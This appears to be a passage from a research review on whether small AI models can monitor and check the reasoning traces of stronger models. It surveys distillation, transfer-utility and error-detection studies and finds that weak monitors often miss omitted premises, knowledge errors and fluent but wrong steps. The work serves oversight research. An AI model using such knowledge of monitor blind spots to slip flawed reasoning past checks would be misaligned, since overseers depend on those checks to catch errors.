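What student models learn from a long trace may have little to do with the facts in it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged copies of such traces. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests.

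| Training material | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Traces with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Traces without sentences containing "wait", "but" and the like | 63.0 |
| Traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Only the final write-up, without the reasoning before it | 49.5 |
| Traces with all steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 |

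False statements in the traces did little harm, but putting true statements in the wrong order removed the benefit of training. The model could evidently learn how to structure a good solution even when most of the arithmetic in its examples was wrong, though replacing every digit lowered the score to 2.7.

The final write-up is close to a textbook worked example because it gives a tidy solution without the search that led to it. This student performed worse after training on such write-ups than with no training at all, which fits the idea that strong students benefit from seeing the search. However, the shortened traces also taught the student to write shorter answers, which may have reduced its accuracy. More importantly, nobody repeated this experiment with a small student, for which cognitive load theory predicts the opposite result.

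False content matters far more for a monitor than for a student. Suppose a trace of the ticket problem gives the cost of three tickets as 7 × 41 = 926 dollars and the discount as 83 percent of 205. A student could still learn from it to take off the discount before adding the tax, but a monitor checking whether the total is right could not use any of the figures.

### Traces that people find readable

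Traces that people find easy to follow aren't necessarily the best training material either. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used questions about which events overlapped in time, each with a short list of facts. They trained four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of these traces, explanations written afterwards, or short traces that a program built from the relevant facts, which made them verifiably correct. Separately, 100 people rated the traces, 25 for each kind.

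Training on R1's traces produced the best student in three of four cases, but people liked those traces least. Readers rated whether they could follow each step without confusion at 3.46 out of 5 for R1's traces and 4.84 for the program's. They rated mental demand at 4.65 for R1's traces and 2.31 for the program's. Yet the program's traces were among the worst training material for all four models.

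This result doesn't fit neatly with a small-model gap, because the smallest student, with 1 billion parameters, gained the most from R1's traces. Perhaps questions that depend on one or two facts lead to less search than competition mathematics does.

Bhambri and colleagues asked readers how clear the traces seemed but did not test whether they could find mistakes, so their results do not show that what is good for training is bad for oversight. Schröppel's readers preferred the clearer format but were no better at judging solutions when they used it.

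### Teachers between two extremes

Since long traces hold more information and short ones are easier to learn, a trace somewhere in between might suit small students best. Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, produced such traces by averaging the weights of two teachers:

teacher = λ × short-answer model + (1 − λ) × reasoning model.

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the blended teacher reasons less before answering. Both original models have 32 billion parameters and come from the same family, so they presumably differ mostly in writing style rather than knowledge. The table shows the scores, in percent, of a 3-billion-parameter student after learning from each blend.

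| λ | Grade-school mathematics | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reasoning model) | 80.8 | 54.1 | 27.0 |
| 0.2 | 83.1 | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| 0.4 | 84.0 | 63.5 | 36.9 |
| 0.6 | 84.5 | 62.2 | 39.2 |
| 0.8 | 84.6 | 63.2 | 38.0 |
| 1 (short-answer model) | 83.5 | 62.2 | 35.0 |

The best blend was always an intermediate one, but it beat the short-answer model by only 1 to 4 points, and scores on AMC 2023 varied by about 5 points between runs. The reasoning model's disadvantage was much larger. So a separate study, using a newer version of the QwQ teacher, also found that long traces do harm in mathematics.

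Lan and colleagues also devised a way to choose the best trace for a given student. For each token i in a trace, let Sᵢ be the student's surprise at it (the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave it), and let Uᵢ be the total probability the student gave to tokens it thought likelier. The score of a trace is

score = Σ Sᵢ(1 − Uᵢ)⁴ ÷ Σ Sᵢ.

A trace scores high if most of its surprises come from tokens that the student already ranked near the top, so it is new to the student but not foreign. Training on the highest-scoring correct solution to each problem gave 66.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 63.3 percent for a random solution from the same pool and 59.0 percent for the lowest-scoring one.

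This is the best support for the familiarity account in the distillation studies, because all the solutions were correct and came from the same set of teachers. It isn't conclusive, since the lowest-scoring solutions may also have been the longest.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, used blended teachers with even smaller students, of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They found the same problem as Kajitsuka and colleagues, with students scoring below their untrained versions in 41 of 54 cases.

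Their results also suggest that long traces do so badly in large part because students trained on them often fail to reach an answer. Accuracy rose as the teachers' solutions became shorter, mostly because the students more often finished their answers before reaching the length limit. Among finished answers, accuracy fell as the solutions became shorter in eight of nine combinations of teachers and student. This doesn't mean that students trained on longer solutions reasoned better, because they finished fewer problems, and easier ones.

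Length and style usually change together in these teachers, but in one of the three pairs they changed partly independently. The first step in λ halved the length of the solutions while the teacher still wrote a separate thinking section, and the next step removed that section. Kim and colleagues had found a set of weight changes in the students that was associated with hesitant, monologue-like reasoning. About 55 percent of it remained after the first step and 17 percent of that remained after the second, although the solutions shortened by a similar proportion each time. Students seem to learn the style of a long trace partly separately from its length, so the familiarity account and the load account could both be right, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only one pair of teachers.

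### Better answers with worse steps

When distillation does improve accuracy, it may make the student's own traces less reliable. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's solutions to medical exam questions. The student's accuracy, measured by a vote among 64 of its answers, rose from 74.7 to 84.1 percent. They then had another model judge steps of the student's reasoning one at a time, given the question and the correct answer. The share of steps with a factual error rose from 30.6 to 50.3 percent.

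The judging model may have been too strict, but two clinical experts who did not know which model wrote each step found a similar change. One marked 22.8 percent of steps as wrong before training and 35.8 percent after, and the other marked 23.7 percent before and 36.6 percent after. In one example, both versions of the student chose the right answer, but the trained version confused a kidney's inability to dilute urine with an inability to concentrate it.

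Even on questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of steps with errors rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent. Errors rose less when the teacher was weaker, and less in students with 14 or 32 billion parameters. In a much weaker student, Mistral-7B, training improved the steps as well as the answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the problem arises when a student can imitate an expert's way of explaining but lacks the knowledge to get each claim right. Multiple-choice answers don't correct this, because a student can pick the right letter for a wrong reason.

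These traces are hard for a weak monitor to check. They are fluent and somewhat shorter than before (7.0 steps on average, down from 8.8), and more of them reach the right answer, so a monitor can't rely on a wrong answer to reveal errors in the steps. Counting interacting elements would not identify these traces either. A monitor mostly needs to know some physiology to catch the confusion about the kidney.

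### Writing a trace and reading one

A distilled student has to write traces like those it learned from, so one trained on 3,000-token traces has to keep its own reasoning on course for about that long, and a mistake or loop anywhere can keep it from reaching the right answer. A monitor gets the finished trace and may only need to write a verdict. The students' failure to finish is therefore weak evidence about whether the same models could follow a long trace that someone else had completed, and the damage from training doesn't carry over to monitoring either.

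Training also tolerates errors better than checking does. A student learns from thousands of traces and can learn what they have in common even when many details are false, as it did when most of the digits were random. A monitor has only one trace to check, and a single wrong digit may be the error it has to find. A tidy final solution could therefore be poor training material for a strong student and still be the easiest thing for a monitor to check.

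Distillation is probably the least useful predictor of oversight among the four things a weak model can do with a trace. Transfer utility avoids some of these difficulties because it involves no training, but the small model is still trying to reach the right answer rather than find someone else's mistake.

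## Measuring how well weak models use and judge strong models' traces

Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer utility, which is how much part of a single trace helps a small model. This is closer to the monitor's situation than the distillation experiments were. They then tested whether the models whose traces helped most also wrote the traces that weak monitors judged best. This is the closest direct test so far of which traces a weak monitor can check, although it compares traces from different models rather than several versions of one trace.

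They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,598 logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The two main readers were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion), both non-reasoning models from 2024.

### How transfer utility works

Roytburg and colleagues split each correct trace into sentences. After every third sentence, they gave the reader the problem and the trace up to that point, presenting the trace as the reader's own. The reader could then write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering. Because traces differ in length, they recorded each result by the percentage of the trace the reader had seen.

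Let A(x) be the share of problems that the reader gets right after seeing the first x percent of the trace. Then

first-order transfer utility = average of A(x) over all values of x.

A second formula measures how evenly the help is spread. Let h(x) be the share of traces on which the reader first gets the right answer at x percent, leaving out traces on which it never does. Then

second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) ÷ log(number of cut-off points).

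The numerator is the entropy of h, which is highest when first successes are equally common at every cut-off point and zero when they all occur at the same point.

Suppose there are four cut-off points, and a reader that finds the right answer at one keeps it at all later ones. Three writers might give these results.

| Writer | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
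| Helps gradually | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Helps only at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gives everything away at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gradual writer adds a quarter of the successes at each point, so h is always 0.25 and the entropy reaches its maximum, log 4. The last writer gets a perfect first-order score, perhaps just by stating the answer in its first sentence. Roytburg and colleagues added the second-order score to detect such writers.

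The second-order score adds little information beyond trace length. Its rank correlation with length is −0.91, so models with longer traces tend to score lower. Part of this effect is probably mechanical, because three sentences make up 1 percent of a 300-sentence trace but 10 percent of a 30-sentence one. The problems a reader finds easy therefore cluster at the very start of long traces but spread out over short ones. From here on, "transfer utility" means the first-order score.

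Roytburg and colleagues also measured three things that might make a trace inefficient. Length is the number of tokens. Redundancy is the share of sentences that closely resemble an earlier sentence, measured by comparing sentence embeddings from a small model. Backtracking is the number of steps that abandon or revise an approach, as counted by Gemini 2.5 Flash. When two people labeled 60 of the traces, their labels usually matched Gemini's on whether a trace backtracked, but their counts often differed from Gemini's.

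### Which models' traces help most

The table gives averages over the three sets of problems, in order of transfer utility.

| Model | Problems solved | Tokens per trace | Repeated sentences | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 31% | 61.2% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 18% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4,767 | 22% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 3,783 | 16% | 52.5% |
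| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 3,372 | 24% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 3,747 | 33% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 686 | 10% | 45.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 696 | 11% | 44.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2,141 | 8% | 43.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 3,099 | 23% | 43.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1,462 | 7% | 43.0% |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 960 | 14% | 41.8% |

In their abstract, Roytburg and colleagues say that the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. The efficiency claim holds up fairly well, since the five models with the shortest traces all rank seventh or lower. The performance claim depends on OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which have the third and fourth highest accuracy, rank first and third for transfer utility.

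The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39 across the 36 combinations of model and problem set, but much of that comes from pooling the sets. Readers did better on the science questions, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the strong models did worst on them. Within each set, the correlations calculated from the published figures are only about −0.25 in mathematics, −0.13 in science and −0.06 in logic, and with 12 models none is distinguishable from zero.

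Even these results may be too negative. Roytburg and colleagues stopped every model at 8,192 tokens. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on the science questions and got 29 percent of them right, and it probably hit the limit on many of them. The limit lowers the accuracy of models that write long traces, and those models tend to have high transfer utility. So these results provide little evidence that a model's traces become less useful to weak readers as the model becomes more capable.

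The choice of problems may also have affected the ranking. According to the main text, transfer utility covers only problems that all 12 models solved, but according to the appendix, it covers whichever problems each model solved. If the appendix is correct, a model that solved only the easier problems would have an unfair advantage. QwQ-32B, which ranks fourth, solved just 40 percent of the mathematics problems.

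### Length and copied answers

Length predicts transfer utility much better than accuracy does. The rank correlation between length and transfer utility is 0.68 overall and 0.83 within both mathematics and science. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, which compares traces at the same percentage of their length, so the reader of a longer trace has seen more tokens. A tenth of Kimi-K2-Thinking's average trace is about 430 tokens, compared with about 70 for Gemma 3 12B.

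Roytburg and colleagues reply that the ranking holds when they remove the part of transfer utility that length predicts. The adjusted ranking correlates with the original at 0.73 over all 36 combinations. The correlation is 0.80 in logic but only 0.41 in mathematics and 0.44 in science, which is too low to rule out chance. Comparing readers after a fixed number of tokens, such as the first 500 of every trace, would separate length from quality more cleanly.

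Weak models may also copy an answer stated in the trace. Correct mathematics traces typically state the answer about 87 percent of the way through, but 16 percent state it in the first half. When Roytburg and colleagues dropped every opening that contained the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science. OpenReasoning-32B came first in all three sets, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three. This correction may lower Kimi-K2-Thinking's rank too much, because a trace that states its answer early keeps only its short openings, which help less whichever model wrote them.

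In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of three stronger models into ten parts and gave four weaker models progressively more of each trace. To separate copying from reasoning, they made the weaker models answer immediately in one condition and let them continue reasoning first in the other.

On AIME competition problems, readers who answered at once depended almost entirely on finding the answer in the trace. In 94.5 percent of the cases where they succeeded, they first did so only after the trace had stated the answer. When readers could continue reasoning, they first succeeded before that point in 88 percent of successful cases. In a sample of these earlier successes, the opening of the trace had supplied an approach to the problem in about half the cases and intermediate results in about half.

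When readers were given the whole trace, their average accuracy was within a fraction of a percentage point of the writers', although one reader solved only 16 percent of the problems by itself. A weak model may therefore reach the right answer from a complete trace while understanding very little of it. Transfer utility is more informative because it includes many partial traces, which the reader has to continue.

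Roytburg and colleagues found that incorrect traces lowered readers' accuracy by about 33 percentage points on average, but readers still did best with the writers whose correct traces had helped most (the two rankings had correlations of 0.64 to 0.81). This suggests that high transfer utility doesn't only mean that readers copied more, because then the same writers' incorrect traces should have misled readers most. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a writer that fails on easy problems produces incorrect traces for problems its readers may be able to solve anyway. QwQ-32B failed on most of the mathematics problems, and readers did best with its incorrect mathematics traces.

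### The monitoring test

A monitor has to judge a finished trace that may be wrong, rather than continue a correct one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore asked Phi, Llama-3.2-1B and a third small model, OLMo-3-7B, to check traces from 11 of the 12 writers (all but OpenReasoning-32B). Each monitor saw the problem and the whole trace, then answered in one word whether the reasoning was fully correct.

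The incorrect traces contained either natural errors, which the models made themselves on problems that most of them got wrong, or injected errors. To inject an error, Gemini 2.5 Pro edited a correct trace to include one subtle mistake and carried it through to a wrong answer. In the example it received, two oranges at $3 each are priced at $5 instead of $6, which makes the total $13 instead of $14.

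Natural errors are more realistic than injected ones, but a strong model fails on harder problems than a weak one, so apparent differences between writers may come from the problems. Injecting errors avoids this by allowing the same problems to be used for every writer. However, the injected errors all come from one editor, and a monitor might notice the editing rather than the mistake.

The next table shows the rank correlations between writers' transfer utility and Phi's success at judging their traces. With 11 writers, a correlation has to be above about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

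| Problems and errors | Recall | Precision | Precision, allowing for length | F1 | F1, allowing for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, injected | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, natural | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Logic, injected | −0.32 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Logic, natural | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Science, injected | −0.36 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
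| Science, natural | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.71 | −0.44 |

#### Mathematics

The link with transfer utility is strongest in mathematics, where Phi caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms on traces from high-utility writers. Trace length explains only a little of this link for injected errors. It explains more for natural errors, where the link between transfer utility and F1 falls just short of significance after accounting for length.

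A correlation can be high even when the differences between writers are small. On injected errors, Phi's precision ranged from 0.86 for the worst writer to 1.00 for Kimi-K2-Thinking, so most of its flags were correct whoever wrote the trace. The differences were larger on natural errors, where Phi caught 81 percent of DeepSeek-R1's incorrect traces but only 35 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's. GPT-OSS-120B writes much shorter traces, but it also solved 96 percent of the problems, so its few failures may have been unusually hard to detect.

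Phi solved only 21 percent of the mathematics problems by itself, yet its balanced accuracy as a monitor was 0.87 on injected errors and 0.79 on natural ones. Checking written steps appears to be easier for it than finding them. This fits the reasoning behind the prediction about full steps, though many of the injected errors may have been obvious.

Roytburg and colleagues write that the result in mathematics holds for all three monitors, but it does so only for precision, and even that link is not significant for Llama-3.2-1B on natural errors. With OLMo-3-7B as the monitor, transfer utility predicted F1 well on injected errors (0.84) but barely on natural ones (0.14). OLMo caught 80 percent of Gemma 3 27B's natural errors and only 23 percent of Kimi-K2-Thinking's, although Kimi had the highest transfer utility.

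With Llama-3.2-1B as the monitor, recall on injected errors fell as transfer utility rose (correlation −0.75), and so did F1 (−0.61). These correlations may mean little, because the monitor's balanced accuracy on those errors was 0.40, worse than guessing. But a monitor that accepted traces more readily as they became fuller would show the same drop in recall, and Phi's recall on injected errors also tended to fall in logic and science.

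#### Logic

On injected errors in logic, high transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. Phi caught between 24 and 42 percent of the incorrect traces, regardless of which model wrote them, while its precision varied from 0.13 to 0.93. A fuller trace apparently helped Phi accept sound reasoning but not reject bad reasoning. This is useful to an operator who has to deal with false alarms, but cognitive load theory predicts a different benefit, that monitors will catch more errors when a trace shows full steps.

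The results for natural errors in logic were very different. Phi caught at least 94 percent of the failures by Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but only 14 percent of Gemma 3 27B's and 7 percent of Gemma 3 12B's. Phi's F1 depended almost entirely on the length of a writer's traces (0.89), and transfer utility added nothing after allowing for length.

The 8,192-token limit may also explain this. The first three models averaged more than 5,000 tokens per logic question, so many of their failed traces were probably cut off before reaching a conclusion. A monitor can detect an unfinished trace without following the argument. The Gemma models averaged about 700 tokens, so their failures were presumably complete but flawed arguments, and Phi missed nearly all of these.

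#### Science

In graduate-level science, no positive link remains after controlling for length. Phi was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.57 on injected errors and 0.54 on natural ones, and it caught none of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural errors. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. A monitor can recompute a sum from the numbers in the trace, but it needs outside knowledge to tell whether a physical constant or a reaction mechanism is right.

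This fits the knowledge account, and so does a result from Cheng and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that depends heavily on knowledge, their four readers already differed before seeing any of the trace, and their order stayed much the same until they had seen nearly all of it. On the competition problems, the same readers were almost indistinguishable when they had to answer immediately.

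Cognitive load can't be ruled out as an explanation, though, because science questions may also have more interacting elements than school mathematics, and nobody counted them. Giving the monitor a short list of the facts each trace relies on would help distinguish the two explanations. If the problem is missing knowledge, the monitor's accuracy should rise wherever the list appears in the prompt.

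### Reward models

Reward models score a model's output, and developers often use the scores in training. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether three of them give higher scores to traces that weak readers can use. Across all the traces, the two that give a single overall score slightly favoured writers with low transfer utility (correlations of −0.26 and −0.30). The third, which scores each step, showed no preference. On the 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, all three correlations were between −0.05 and −0.09.

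The weak preference therefore seems to reflect which models were right more often. Training a model to score well with these reward models would not encourage it to write traces that weaker readers can follow, unlike training it directly against a weak verifier.

### Reading the results against the predictions

The result that fits cognitive load theory least is that long, repetitive traces helped weak models most. The redundancy effect implies that repetition should do harm, but in the published averages, models that wrote more repetitive traces tended to have higher transfer utility, with rank correlations of about 0.7 in mathematics, 0.5 in science and 0.3 in logic. Backtracking shows no clear pattern. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B backtracked about equally often but rank fourth and tenth.

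Long traces contain more repetition but also more of everything else, so these figures rule out only a large harm from repetition. OpenReasoning-32B repeated far fewer of its sentences than Kimi-K2-Thinking and helped readers nearly as much. The measure of redundancy is also crude. It counts as redundant a reminder placed just before a result is needed, which should help according to the split-attention effect, and probably some sentences that add information but differ from earlier ones only in a number.

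Short traces from capable models helped weak readers less, as the prediction about full steps implies. Both the load account and the missing-information account can explain this, since GPT-OSS-120B may leave out steps that a weak reader cannot supply quickly enough, or facts that any reader would need.

Stronger readers could help separate these accounts, and they ranked the writers in much the same order as weak readers did. On a sample of mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B's unaided accuracy was 53 percentage points higher than the average for the two small readers, yet its ranking of the writers correlated at 0.92 with Phi's. The gap between the best and worst writers was almost as large for Llama (23 points) as for Phi (26 points).

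If detail that helps a weak reader hindered a strong one, the writers of long traces should have fallen in the strong reader's ranking. They didn't, which counts against a strong expertise reversal and is closer to what the missing-information account predicts. Strong readers may still need the detail less, which would be a weaker form of the effect. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that strong readers could use even the most compressed traces almost fully, while weaker readers could use them only in part. The traces also differed in content and style, so compression may not explain the difference.

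Models benefit modestly more from traces written by models in their own family. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced Phi with Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, transfer utility in mathematics rose by 33 points for writers built on Qwen models and by 24 points for the others. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a small Qwen model gained more from a larger Qwen model's partial traces than from GPT-OSS-20B's, though it gained from both. A monitor from the same family as the model it watches might therefore follow the traces slightly more easily, but nobody has tested whether it would catch more errors.

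None of these results can show cause and effect. Each correlation in the monitoring test is based on at most 11 writers, who differ in knowledge, style, trace length and the kinds of mistakes they make, as well as in how much they leave out. A causal test would require adding or removing steps in one writer's traces and giving both versions to the same monitors. The monitors would also need to be newer, since small models from 2024 may fail for reasons that no longer apply to current ones.

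Such a test would also need a measure of element interactivity, and people may be poor judges of how high it is for a model. Bachmann and colleagues let models continue from successive points in a trace, 128 times from each, and recorded how often they reached the right answer. In one problem, a walker's speed and the time spent in a coffee shop are both unknown. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, setting up the two equations and solving them for the speed raised the chance of success only a little. Most of the gain came from then putting the speed back into an equation to find the time, which a person would find much easier than the earlier steps.

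If elements are counted as they are for people, the equations should have been the hard part. The same procedure could give a count suited to the monitor, because a step adds much more to a model's chance of success when the model tends to get that step wrong than when it can reliably produce it. An experimenter could then plant errors in both kinds of step and see which ones the monitor misses.

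## Experiments on which errors verifiers miss

When experimenters plant errors in a trace, the results depend heavily on the kind of error they choose. Both people and models miss more omissions of something the trace needs than false statements, such as a wrong price.

### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared three kinds of error in reasoning about everyday morality. They used 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and had GPT-4V explain step by step whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some explanations alone and changed each of the others in one of three ways: deleting a sentence the verdict depended on (omission), reversing a claim so that it clashed with the rest (contradiction), or adding a plausible detail that neither the image nor the text supported (invention).

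Eight hundred people each read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models that can read images did the same task. Three were leading commercial models, and three were open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Error | Caught by people | Caught by models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 50–88% |

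People also reported an error in 15.5 percent of the unaltered explanations. An omission therefore raised the rate by only about 24 percentage points, compared with more than 50 for a contradiction or an invention.

Disagreeing with a verdict made people more likely to report an error but no better at finding one. When the verdict was wrong, they caught 48 percent of omissions and 82 percent of contradictions, compared with 31 and 55 percent when it was right. But false alarms also rose, from 4 to 27 percent. After subtracting false alarms, people did about equally well in both cases.

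People reported errors in 40.5 percent of explanations with confident phrases such as "without doubt" and in 50.4 percent of those with tentative words such as "might". The two versions had the same steps and almost the same length, so cognitive load is unlikely to explain the difference.

An operator who asked a model the same question several times and averaged its verdicts would still miss most omissions. When Park and colleagues put the same explanations to a model five times, it caught contradictions every time but omissions in only 28.4 percent of calls. It missed 58 percent of the omissions all five times.

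### Why omissions are hard to catch

According to the load account, a reader has to work out what belongs in the gap, which adds elements that are not on the page. According to the missing-information account, there may be nothing to catch, because nothing on the page is false. Park and colleagues did not design their study to distinguish these accounts, but they also tried three different instructions on the same explanations, and the results suggest that neither account is the main reason verifiers miss gaps.

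| Instruction to the model | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Inventions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Look for these three kinds of error, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the errors raised the detection of omissions from 31 to 79 percent without adding false alarms. The explanations had not changed, so the reader still had to supply the same missing elements. Most likely, the model had not counted a missing premise as a "factual or logical error" or had not checked for one. Load may still have played some part, because a definition narrows the search, much as checklists helped code reviewers.

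An operator can therefore improve a monitor just by telling it what counts as an error. Telling it to look for one kind of error is riskier. With the last instruction, the model caught only 11 percentage points more omissions and rejected half of the sound explanations. The model tested was probably strong, so a small monitor may benefit less from definitions.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested smaller judges on solutions to grade-school word problems. Some lacked a required calculation, and others contained an invented fact. The judges had to say whether the answer followed. The table shows how often they said it did not.

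| Judge | Sound solution | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2 billion | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

A verifier may be right to accept a solution with a deleted step, because the answer can still follow if the verifier can fill in the step. That could be why the larger Gemma model objected to deleted steps less often than the smaller one. Cognitive load theory would predict the same, since a step that is hard for a novice to fill in may be trivial for an expert. But the evidence is weak, because the two Gemma models ran at different numerical precision and the smaller Qwen model accepted nearly everything.

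Madiraju also had the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model continue solutions in which an intermediate value was missing or wrong. When the value came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 97.9 percent of the time if the value was missing and 34.5 percent of the time if the value was wrong. It pointed out the wrong values in only 34 percent of cases. So a small model can often fill in a missing value, but it tends to use a wrong one unless someone asks it to check.

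### Errors that come to light later

A mistake can look sound when it first appears and cause a visible problem only later. Suppose a trace of the ticket problem gives the 25 percent discount as 25 dollars instead of 30. A careless checker may accept this and notice an error only when a later line gives the reduced price as 95 dollars and equates it with three quarters of 120. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the origin of an error (here, the discount) from its exposure (the reduced price).

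In the PRO method, a model judges whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports the step after it. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, PRO breaks the two steps into smaller pieces and checks them again. The model then proposes up to five origins for the inconsistency and tries repairing each one to see whether the inconsistency goes away.

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with a method that checks each part of a trace only against what came before. The table shows the percentage of faulty traces in which each method found the first wrong step.

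| Checking model | School mathematics, earlier steps only | School mathematics, PRO | Medicine, earlier steps only | Medicine, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 68.1 | 68.1 | 27.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 71.0 | 76.8 | 28.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 33.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 68.6 | 70.5 | 12.4 | 27.1 |

The gains in medicine are large, perhaps because a wrong early diagnosis can lead to many statements that are reasonable on their own. But PRO also rejected more sound medical traces with every model. The average of PRO's success rates on sound and faulty traces was more than one point higher in only one of the eight comparisons, Llama on medicine.

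A checker that looks only at earlier steps does not have the later step that exposes an error, so its problem is missing information rather than split attention. A fairer baseline for PRO is a model that reads the whole trace at once, because that model has to connect a step with a consequence that appears elsewhere. PRO found more first errors than this baseline in six of eight comparisons, as we would expect if putting the relevant steps side by side helps.

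This is still weak evidence for split attention, because PRO also makes extra checks and tries repairs. On a structured addition task, PRO's advantage over the method that looks only at earlier steps grew with the depth of the problem. With Llama as the checker, PRO's score fell from 98.4 to 56.5 percent between depths 2 and 8, while the other method's fell from 99.4 to 46.6. But deeper problems also give the checker more places to look. A direct test would move the point where an error is exposed further from its origin and change nothing else. It would also need weaker monitors, since the smallest checker here had 32 billion parameters.

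### Checking a step with only its premises

Removing unrelated steps also brings related facts together. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that a reader needs to verify it. In the faulty ticket trace, the last line adds the reduced price and the tax, so its premises are the two lines that state them. The number of premises is similar to element interactivity, but it does not depend on what the reader knows.

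In Mukherjee and colleagues' method, a model first finds the premises of each step. It then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only those premises. The last line of the ticket trace passes both checks, because 90 + 12 is 102, but it relies on a wrong tax figure. They call this an accumulation error and find such errors by tracing the links between steps, without asking the model to judge again.

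This method identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than giving a model the whole trace so far. The improvement fits the predictions about distant premises and clutter, but it may also come from splitting one complicated question into several simple ones. It may not be robust. When Wang and colleagues tried the method with four models on other school mathematics traces, two models found more first errors than they did when checking the whole trace, and the other two found fewer. Three of the four also rejected more sound traces.

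Weak monitors may struggle to find the premises. On grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 8B found 89 percent of them and Llama 3.1 70B found 98 percent, while Qwen2.5 7B found 64 percent and Qwen2.5 32B found 95 percent. A weak monitor would do better if the model that wrote the trace also listed the premises, although Schröppel's readers got such a list and were no better at judging solutions.

Breaking down missed errors by the number of premises would test the prediction about element interactivity fairly directly. For a fair comparison, the planted errors would have to be equally large and equally far from their premises.

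### Wrong plans and correct arithmetic

Some failed traces contain no false calculation. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) had Llama 2 7B solve grade-school word problems and checked its equations with a computer algebra program. In 67.1 percent of the failed traces, every equation was true.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so she makes 18 dollars a day. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Each calculation is correct, but the model had no reason to multiply the eggs by three.

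Hegde also trained a detector on these equation checks, the wording of the trace, and other signs, such as whether the trace used the numbers in the problem. It flagged 12 percent of the traces with a wrong plan and 18.3 percent of the correct ones, so it was worse than chance at telling the two apart.

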